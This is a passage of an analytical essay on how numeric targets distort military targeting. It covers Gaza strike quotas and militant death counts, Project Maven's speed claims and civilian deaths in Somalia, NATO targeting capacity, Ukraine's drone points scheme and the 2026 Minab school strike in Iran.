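The army's logs could show how much quota pressure added to the effect of policy. If policy alone mattered, the threshold should have changed only when new orders arrived, rather than falling on days when the list ran short and rising again when new intelligence arrived. B. described this daily pattern, but his memory alone cannot establish how often it happened or how many people died as a result.

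Even with the logs, it might not be possible to separate the effects of policy and quota pressure completely. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths fell from 15 to 5 after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and that the army then raised it again. If the army raised the limit because there were too few strikes, quota pressure changed the policy itself.

Whether any of this was a Goodhart effect depends on the army's real objective. Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, and they quote an officer who understood that "the objective is to destroy". In that case the number of targets was a fairly good measure of what the army wanted and had not been corrupted. Israel rejects this account. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports its position that it went to great lengths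 to avoid civilian casualties and that Hamas used civilians as human shields. If the army's declared objective was its real one, bombing police officers and other weak targets to make up for a slow day raised the count without advancing that objective.

### Militants killed

The number of militants killed is more closely connected to the declared aim of dismantling Hamas's military wing. But the public figure fell at times, which a running total of the dead cannot do. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation from August 2025 with Local Call and the *Guardian*, collects the public claims.

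| Date | Militants killed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | more than 10,000 | a senior security official |
| December 2023 | 7,860 | a military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | the army |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | the army |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | the army |
| November 2024 | close to 20,000 | Netanyahu |
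| January 2025 | 20,000 | Halevi |
| May 2025 | 8,900 | the classified intelligence database |
| June 2025 | 23,000 | military sources cited by an Israeli research centre |

Some of the drops may reflect a stricter standard, as the words "with high probability" suggest. The method also changed during the war. An official security source said that the army at first relied on commanders' reports, for example that they had killed five terrorists. Its Southern Command used such reports to estimate about 17,000 dead by late 2024, without a list of names.

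The intelligence database lists 47,653 people whom military intelligence considers active in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and it records a death as certain only if a specific piece of intelligence supports it. In May 2025 it contained 7,330 certain deaths and 1,570 probable ones, a total of 8,900, or about half of the Southern Command's estimate. A commander could not raise this total just by reporting a higher number on the radio.

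People who served with Israeli units have said that the units counted civilians as fighters. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", and that by one brigade's account it had killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in its area. An officer in a battalion at Rafah said that it had killed about 100 people and recorded them all as terrorists, although only two were armed. *Haaretz* found that only 10 of the 200 people one division reported as terrorists could be confirmed as Hamas members. These accounts cover only a few units, and investigators may have heard about them because they were the worst, but units in Vietnam had padded their body counts in the same way.

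It is less clear why the counts were exaggerated. Three sources said that Sariel sent Unit 8200 a daily graph of militants killed, called the "war dashboard", as a measure of success. One compared it to officers watching a football match. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, said the army had created a measure under which "the more you killed, the more you succeeded", and that people lied as a result. Sariel declined to comment.

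Brik describes a Goodhart effect, but the dashboard belonged to an intelligence unit, and the doubtful reports came mainly from troops on the ground. None of the witnesses said that a commander had been promoted for a high count or removed for a low one. Troops who had shot an unarmed person also had a reason to call him a terrorist even if nobody was counting. Some members of a parliamentary committee thought the army had inflated the total to produce a ratio of two civilians to each militant, which its spokesman had called "tremendously positive". If they were right, the inflated total was meant for the public, and commanders need not have been seeking high counts.

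### How firm is 83 per cent?

The investigation compared the database with the Gaza Health Ministry's toll of 53,000 deaths in May 2025. If all 8,900 militants are included in that toll, the civilian share is

(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%

Counting only the certain deaths raises it to 86 per cent.

At the end of July 2025, the army told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting militants was a complex process, and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the *Guardian* asked about the same data, the army called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not explain what was wrong or give its own figure, but it had confirmed that the database existed.

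The headline's "at least" is too strong. The intelligence sources said the real number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database omits members whom nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. Counting them as militants would lower the civilian share. The share would be 62 per cent with Halevi's figure of 20,000 dead militants and 57 per cent with the 23,000 reported in June. Netanyahu's claim of one civilian for each militant would require 26,500 dead militants.

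The death toll is also uncertain, and correcting it would probably raise the civilian share. Studies cited in the investigation suggest that the ministry may have missed tens of thousands of deaths. If the true toll was 20,000 higher and all of the uncounted dead were civilians, the share would be 88 per cent. In December 2024, Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the analyst Muhammad Shehada that they estimated about 6,500 of their members had died, including political staff. That is close to the database's figure, though armed groups have reasons to report low losses.

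Neither the public totals nor the database includes new recruits. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war, compared with the 8,900 deaths in the database. By those figures, Israel had not reached what American planners in Vietnam called the crossover point, when enemy losses exceed replacements. But new recruits are poor replacements for experienced commanders, and by August 2025 Israel had killed most of the two groups' senior command and badly damaged their military infrastructure.

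## Targets per hour and points per hit in the United States, NATO and Ukraine, 2017–2026

The argument over Gaza is partly about whether anyone demanded a particular number of targets. Elsewhere, officials and officers have given numbers publicly. US Army leaders want 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, a retired British air vice-marshal wants NATO to be able to strike hundreds of targets a day, and Ukraine awards its drone units points for hits they can prove on video.

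### From a picture to a nomination

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the project from its best-known product. Project Maven covers many kinds of AI work, including programs that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software officers use to view and act on what those programs find. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main industry partner.

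Computer-vision programs first search satellite images for objects they are trained to recognise, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the detections then appear on a map that the whole headquarters staff can see in real time. In live video, the software draws a yellow box around each object. Analysts check the label and can compare it with other intelligence on the same map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

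The staff then work out which of the detected objects are lawful and valid targets, and rank them. When an officer selects one, the software lists the aircraft or guns that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. It also passes the request up the chain of command for approval and stores the damage assessment.

A detection is therefore only a candidate. Recognising a radar is a different task from showing that its destruction would serve the campaign objective.

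Much of the time saved was previously spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's head of AI, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the work had once required eight or nine separate systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

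### What the yardsticks count

The best-known comparison comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that specialises in rapid deployment. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

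This comparison of staff numbers means little unless the two cells did equally good work. Probasco does not explain whether "performance" meant speed, the number of targets, accuracy or some mixture. The corps was also shooting at practice targets in an exercise, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. None of that war's 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed the intended man, even though the 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in American history.

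Army leaders hope that the system will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, though Probasco does not define "high-quality". Dismissing a target counts as a decision, just as choosing one does, so an officer who rejects a bad candidate does not fall behind. That makes it a better measure than a count of nominations. However, software that proposed many obviously bad targets would make the goal easier to reach, because those are quick to dismiss. The goal also leaves little time for each decision. If a cell of 20 people divided all 1,000 decisions among themselves and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds.

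The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* turned a goal for decisions into a number of targets per hour. The word "probe" allows for some targets to be rejected, but a reader could easily take the figure as the number the Army wants to hit.

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. Probasco approves, and recommends that leaders hold such teams to measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance. Faster targeting is an outcome for software developers because it shows that their product works, so it can be a sensible way to judge them. But for a general trying to win a war it is an output, and it can be a poor way to judge the targeting cell.

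The corps did pay attention to accuracy. One company tested the software continuously, soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy fell. Probasco gives no accuracy figures, though her study is about how the Army developed the system and deliberately leaves out operational details.

The system's first large wartime test came in 2022, when the corps used it to help Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that by May 2022 the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest". These leads often gave a possible target's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days, and its record was 267 in a day. The Ukrainians did the shooting, and Kraus does not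 report how many of the leads were valid or how many they struck.

Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. The models included Anthropic's Claude. "Process" could mean anything from sorting a detection to completing a file, and the figures are not counts of targets struck. CSIS cites a similar claim from Manson's book, where an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

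Cukor's remark gives a rough idea of what such gains would require. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, of which 97 went on gathering data and 3 on analysis. The software could make the work ten times faster by cutting the gathering to 7 minutes, without taking a second from the analysis. If it then became five times faster again, each target would take 2 minutes, which is less than the original analysis alone. With the analysis untouched, the greatest possible gain is

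100 ÷ 3 ≈ 33 times

and the two claimed gains multiply to 50. Cukor's percentages were surely loose, and a larger staff could process more targets without hurrying. But if the figures are anywhere near right, the second gain came partly from people analysing less or from software doing the analysis for them.

Manson said that the ability to verify or cross-check was eroding. She described an Army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He may have been right to accept them all. In an interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she said that the system's developers had identified six points in the decision cycle where a person was involved. By 2023–24, computers were replacing people at three of those points and a person was becoming a supervisor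 at another, though a commander still made the final decision to strike.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Evidence of quality given with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people instead of about 2,000 | Staff needed to match the 2003 cell | None for the targets; operators watched the algorithms' accuracy |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed (a goal) | The undefined term "high-quality" |
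| 70 a day, with a record of 267 | Leads passed to Ukraine | None |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 a day | Targets "processed" | None; Manson thinks checking has weakened |

CSIS states that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but does not measure either. The system's own data could help measure them. Manson notes that it tags every piece of data, so investigators could in principle trace how long an officer spent on a target and what else the officer looked at. The Pentagon has published no such figures, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether a cell that approves 1,000 targets is making good decisions or just clicking through.

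### Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examined civilian deaths from American strikes in Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the project's staff chose the country partly because a failure there would upset few people, and partly because one of them knew a commander.

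Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The totals below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The death figures are minimums, and the deaths per strike are calculated from the totals.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
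| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike. At the earlier average, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

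The evidence that strikes became more dangerous for civilians is weak. The rate rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to slightly more than one in five of 153 (about 32). If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

The increase in strikes is too large to dismiss as chance, but looser rules on strikes are another likely cause. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules. Those rules required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Trump administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more.

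American strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The change of rules also complicates Shabibi's comparison, because the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules.

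Maven also probably did little at first. The early algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they detected everything in view. The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. A Maven contractor then worked alongside the operators and persuaded them to try again, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny puts the first models' accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30 per cent and sometimes below 10, though these figures may not apply to Somalia, because the training footage came from there.

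The software cannot have found more targets while nobody was using it, and it is unclear how many months of the "after" period that was. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures do not support that claim, but they cannot refute it either, because even more civilians might have died under the looser rules without Maven.

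A record of which strikes used Maven's detections would allow a much better comparison. Researchers could also compare months when operators used the software with months when they had disconnected it, or compare Somalia with a place that had the same rule changes but not Maven.

A few individual cases are known. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, and Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it was the wrong target.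 A test of how well the software finds vehicles would still have counted the detection as a success.

The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), another investigation with Airwars, identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in a series of February 2024 strikes in Iraq that the United States acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. Single cases like these can show how a mistake happened, but not whether such mistakes have become more or less common.

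### The case for volume

Slow target analysis can also get people killed. If analysts take eight hours to complete a file on a rocket launcher that moves every six hours, the launcher will keep firing however careful they are, and the people it kills will not appear in any count of mistaken strikes.

Mike Hart, a retired Royal Air Force air vice-marshal and intelligence officer, took part in NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), he writes that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day there, against a fairly weak state. He attributes this partly to the number of aircraft, but also to a shortage of trained targeting staff, systems that could not handle data quickly, and differences in member states' laws and policies. Hart thinks a war against an opponent of similar strength would require hundreds of strikes a day, and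 he wants NATO to increase its capacity more than tenfold without adding staff.

The size of a Russian field army supports his view. Tollast and colleagues estimate what British forces would face from a combined arms army, a formation of several divisions that the head of the British Army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat. One such army recently had 170 drone crews. At full strength, such an army would also have 40 to 45 possible targets among its headquarters and supporting units, dozens of medium-range air-defence systems, and its guns, vehicles and supply depots. If there were 1,000 targets worth hitting, a staff that could develop 25 a day would need 40 days, and one that could develop 300 a day would need less than four. Most of the targets would have moved long before the slower staff reached them.

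These are real military objects, and there are many of them, so a long list doesn't have to include weak targets like those used to pad NATO's list in the Kosovo war.

Hart advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his article calls for large-scale cloud computing. This conflict of interest is a reason to question his remedy more than his account of Libya. A faster targeting staff is also useless without enough weapons, and Tollast and colleagues expect munitions to be scarce. They warn that fast strikes by scattered units could wear an enemy down without defeating him, because nobody would be attacking his forces as a system. They cite evidence from recent NATO exercises that units diverted surveillance to less important tasks.

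Hart's argument supports a larger capacity, which is the number of targets a staff could develop properly if it had to, whereas a quota is the number it must produce. Suppose a staff can handle 300 targets a day and the enemy exposes 40. Without a quota, the staff would nominate those 40 and spend the spare time checking them, but a quota of 300 would require it to find another 260.

A targeting system's capacity can easily become a quota. A government that has paid for a system able to process 300 targets a day may ask why its officers nominate only 40, and the easiest way to show the system's value is to use its full capacity. Tollast and colleagues examined the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme meant to connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons. They took their example of a goal, "XX targets in XX time", from the programme's slides for an industry day in March 2026. The goal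 had no numbers yet, and a specification for software suppliers is not an order to a targeting cell. But once the software arrived, it would be natural for a commander to judge the cell by the same figure.

The slides also listed the principle that assurance, legalities, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards inherently slow a process because they add steps. (A better search tool could speed up a legal review, but the review would still take longer than no review.) Ministry of Defence officials described a more cautious aim of increasing speed and capacity while maintaining quality.

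An army can use exercises to test capacity without setting a quota in wartime. The organisers know what every object is, so they can hide real launchers among decoys and civilian lorries, then count how many launchers the staff find in time and how many lorries they wrongly approve. Both counts are needed because staff could find every launcher by approving every object, while checking everything twice may take so long that the launchers move before any are found.

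### Ukraine's prices

In 2024, Ukraine first tried a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or e-points, in which drone units earn points for the Russian soldiers and equipment they hit. They spend the points on drones and other equipment through Brave1 Market, an online shop that the government opened in 2025, so units that do well can equip themselves better. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, led the scheme.

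To claim points, a Ukrainian unit uploads video of the attack. Analysts in Kyiv check what the drone hit and whether it damaged or destroyed the target, then award the points. An American officer in Vietnam could radio in a body count without submitting footage for outside review.

Ukrainian officials and news reports gave these prices in 2025:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6, then 12 |
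| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

Officials change the point values to change what crews attack. At 40 points, a tank is worth as much as 20 soldiers at 2 points each, about 7 at 6 points, and about 3 at 12. The increases encouraged crews to hunt infantry as Russia was increasingly attacking with small groups on foot. Fedorov told Politico in 2025 that when the points for killing a soldier rose from 2 to 6, the number killed doubled within a month.

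If he is right, the crews respond strongly to changes in points per hit. But his figure does not show that Ukraine's forces became twice as effective, because crews may have switched from attacking vehicles to attacking soldiers, filmed more of the attacks they were already making, or met more Russian infantry that month. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a switch in targets, which the government wanted in this case.

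Ukraine awards ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, because it needs prisoners to exchange for its own captured troops. If crews earned points only for kills, they would miss out on points whenever they let a soldier surrender. The government has also added points for reconnaissance that finds targets and for using ground robots to carry supplies.

Some problems are harder to fix by changing point values. In July 2025 a Ukrainian soldier told the BBC that units wasted time disputing who had made a hit, and attacked Russian vehicles already out of action to earn more points. He did not say how often this happened. An analyst who checks only whether the drone hit a tank will approve an authentic video of a strike on a wreck. To tell that the tank was already out of action, the analyst needs the location and a record of earlier hits.

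The scheme also gives more drones to units that already score highly. This is efficient if those units are more skilful, but wasteful if they score highly only because their sector has more Russians in it. A new unit, or one guarding a quiet stretch of the front, may have trouble earning the equipment it needs to do better. A video also cannot show how much a hit mattered. A unit earns the same 12 points for killing a soldier who is carrying ammunition to a surrounded position as for killing one on a road far from any attack.

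Tollast and colleagues found some evidence from Ukraine that hunting enemy drone crews can divert surveillance from more valuable targets, such as supply hubs. They do not attribute this to the points system. But awarding 25 points for a drone operator gives a unit a reason to hunt crews instead of hubs, unless a hub is worth more to the unit. The government could raise the points for a hub, if it could judge how many dead operators a hub is worth.

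No list of point values can settle all such questions in advance, but Ukraine's can be corrected. The values are explicit, and outsiders know many of them, so soldiers can object to a particular value and officials can change it and observe the effect. Nobody could have revised the informal pressure on the intelligence staff in Anbar this way. Point values also differ from a quota, because a crew with nothing worth attacking earns no points that day but has not disobeyed an order. A unit short of drones may still feel pressure to attack.

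In January 2026 Fedorov became defence minister and set a national goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month. Ukraine had counted about 35,000 in December, which it said it had confirmed on video. The goal was meant to make Russia lose men faster than it could recruit them, the crossover point that American planners pursued in Vietnam. Ukraine bases its count on video, which General Westmoreland could not do. It is also fighting an invading army, so each death serves its aim of stopping the invasion more directly than a death in the Mekong Delta served the American aim of winning over villages. But the video doesn't show how many men Russia can recruit or how many deaths its government will accept, which depend on decisions in Moscow.

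## The Iran war and the argument since, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, weeks after Ukraine set its monthly goal for Russian losses. That morning, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials and critics have argued since then over whether an old database entry, hurried review or targeting software was to blame.

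### Six thousand targets

By 5 March, the sixth day of the war, American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. Artificial Bureaucracy puts the total after three weeks at 6,000. These round totals give a rough daily rate for the American strikes:

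| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next five days | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Next fifteen days | about 4,000 | about 270 |

One would expect the steep drop after the first day if planners had a long target list ready before the war. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have kept a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran, The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports. If so, software that ranked or sorted the first thousand targets may not have found them.

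The public had little else to judge the campaign by. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, counted eight Pentagon press briefings in a war of nearly six weeks, compared with 40 in the first five weeks of the 2003 invasion. A *New York Times* reporter who had covered the military for almost three decades called Central Command's information "pretty bare bones". Cooper's comparison with 2003 was also about output, because it compared the sizes of two bombing campaigns.

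### What was left of Iran's missiles

The Trump administration told the public that the operation had obliterated Iran's military, but classified assessments that leaked in May contradicted this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026), they indicated that Iran still had roughly 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles and had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* gives a similar figure for mobile launchers rather than missiles, reporting that Iran could field up to 70 per cent of those it had before the war. The difference matters because missiles are of little use without launchers.

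The assessments do not show that the bombing failed. Even if they are right, Iran lost nearly a third of its missiles, and it may have been weaker when the strikes ended on 7 April than after a month of repairs. But the assessments show why the count of 6,000 targets struck could not measure the result. A missile site stays in the count after Iran rebuilds it, and it may be counted again if aircraft bomb it again.

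The American military's battle damage assessments could connect strikes to results. Cohen describes the procedure for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two stages establish basic facts, such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence and judge, among other things, how the strike affected the broader mission.

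That third stage had recently become risky for careers. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which usually does this work, assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and contradicted President Trump's claim that they had obliterated Iran's capabilities. Cohen's sources said the finding outraged the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. An officer who remembered this would have reason to prefer reporting the number of strikes, which would not anger anyone in Washington. MACV's leaders in Saigon had faced a similar choice over estimates of enemy strength.

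### What the software did

Central Command confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had merged intelligence and matched targets with units and weapons in Iran. Officials have therefore described how the software helped organise information and plan strikes, but not how many targets it found or how often people rejected its suggestions.

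Sources disagree about the role of language models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kevin Baker rejects this kind of account in his Artificial Bureaucracy essay. He writes that computer vision and sensor fusion, both years older than language models, detect the targets, and that Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions.

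Baker worked from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material, so he can describe what the system's makers built it to do, but officers may have found other uses for it. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because a language model can suggest targets without detecting any, as when an officer asks it to list the naval sites in a province in order of importance. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the figure for Claude's suggestions may be a count of strikes that was later misreported as a count of suggestions.

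Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added.

### The school in Minab

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes. No country in the war other than the United States is known to use them. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182 dead. News reports usually call it a girls'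 school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed.

The school building had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces that still had a naval base next door. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the school and the base in one compound in 2013. In 2016 a fence divided them, and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

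The building's "target coding" in the DIA's database still labelled it a military target when the agency passed the file to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, which cites people briefed on the preliminary inquiry.

The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why nobody had taken the school off the list in the years since American intelligence first advised doing so. The letter describes the analyst's concerns as "ignored", but the Decoder's account suggests that the people who could have acted on them never saw them.

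The imagery in the file was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, and should still have shown a separate building with its own entrance. Newer imagery might not have helped a reviewer who had no reason to doubt the label. Baker compares this with what Lindsay, writing about the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, called circular reporting, in which a growing stack of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while repeating a single error. The comparison fits if each review at Minab started from the same database entry, but the Pentagon has not published the reviews.

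CNN reported in July that, just before the war, the targeting databases carried warnings about badly outdated information on Iranian sites, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. According to the summary in Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), the commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly. Analysts could not update all the files before the strikes began.

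### Findings without a report

Trump first said that Iran had bombed the school. By June he was saying, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." According to Lawfare, the Pentagon had meanwhile opened a formal Army inquiry under a general outside the chain of command of those involved. The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it.

Nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon "was in damage control". A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years. That is a fair reason for a long inquiry, but officers were still planning strikes from the same database that spring, and Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of people see what investigators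 had learned.

Public knowledge of the inquiry's conclusions comes from leaks, which have changed over time. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the mistake looked like ordinary human error (Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Former military officials told Semafor much the same (Newser, *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*, 2026). In September, officials involved in the review pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI, according to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation and adds that the military had relied on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

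The two versions can both be true. Trusting a program to check an old entry is a human decision, and the March officials may have meant only that no algorithm had selected the school. But "overreliance" could mean that analysts skipped a check because Maven displayed the target as ready, or that the Pentagon had cut the analysts who would have done the check and expected software to do it instead. These problems would need different remedies, and the leaks don't make clear which one the investigators meant.

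In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. By mid-October the Pentagon had published no findings. A United Nations fact-finding mission had published its own in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

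### Old data, little time or a demand for numbers

The evidence for stale data is by far the strongest. Satellite images show when the fence went up, people briefed on the inquiry described the DIA's label, and none of the later leaks contradicts either. Without the wrong label, Central Command would have had no reason to target the building.

A shortage of review time is harder to blame. Reviewers missed the school for roughly ten years, when there was no war with Iran and no rush. Baker writes that nobody searched for the school online and that "at a thousand decisions an hour, nobody was going to", but that rate was the Army's goal for its exercises. The 1,000 targets of the first day averaged about 42 an hour across the whole command, and planners had prepared many of them long before.

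Time did matter in the last days. If the reports about the bypassed warnings are correct, commanders knew much of their information was old and chose not to take the time to update it. The usual reason for speed, that a launcher will move before analysts finish its file, does not apply to a building that has been on the list for a decade. Commanders may have wanted to hit the naval base before its crews dispersed, but they could have left out any building on its edge that nobody had checked recently.

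No public evidence shows that anyone demanded a particular number of targets. CNN's sources described a rush to provide targets, which could mean pressure for speed, for numbers, or for both. If superiors would have accepted 700 checked targets instead of 1,000 unchecked ones, the pressure was for speed, but if they would have sent the staff back for another 300, it was to meet a quota. The orders that set the list's size and deadline would show which. Cooper's boast about scale shows that the command was pleased with a high total once it had one, but he made it after the school had been hit.

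Strikes on the naval base at about the same time also give some reason to doubt that planners included the building to pad the list. A planner attacking the base would have gone through its buildings one by one even if the list were short.

A long list did make the old data more dangerous. If, hypothetically, one entry in 500 were a former military building that civilians now use, a list of 100 targets would usually contain no such building, but a list of 6,000 would contain about twelve. An army that plans to strike sixty times as many targets therefore needs a much more accurate database to avoid making more mistakes.

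### Baker on delay

Baker argues more broadly that organisations lose human judgement they need when they speed up. An organisation that runs on formal procedure, he writes, needs people to interpret the rules and notice when a case does not fit them. It cannot admit that it depends on their discretion, because its authority comes from seeming to follow rules. Their work therefore goes unrecorded, and a reformer looking for waste sees only meetings, repeated questions and delay. Baker thinks Palantir's software kept the official steps of targeting, as columns on a screen, but removed the occasions on which somebody might have objected.

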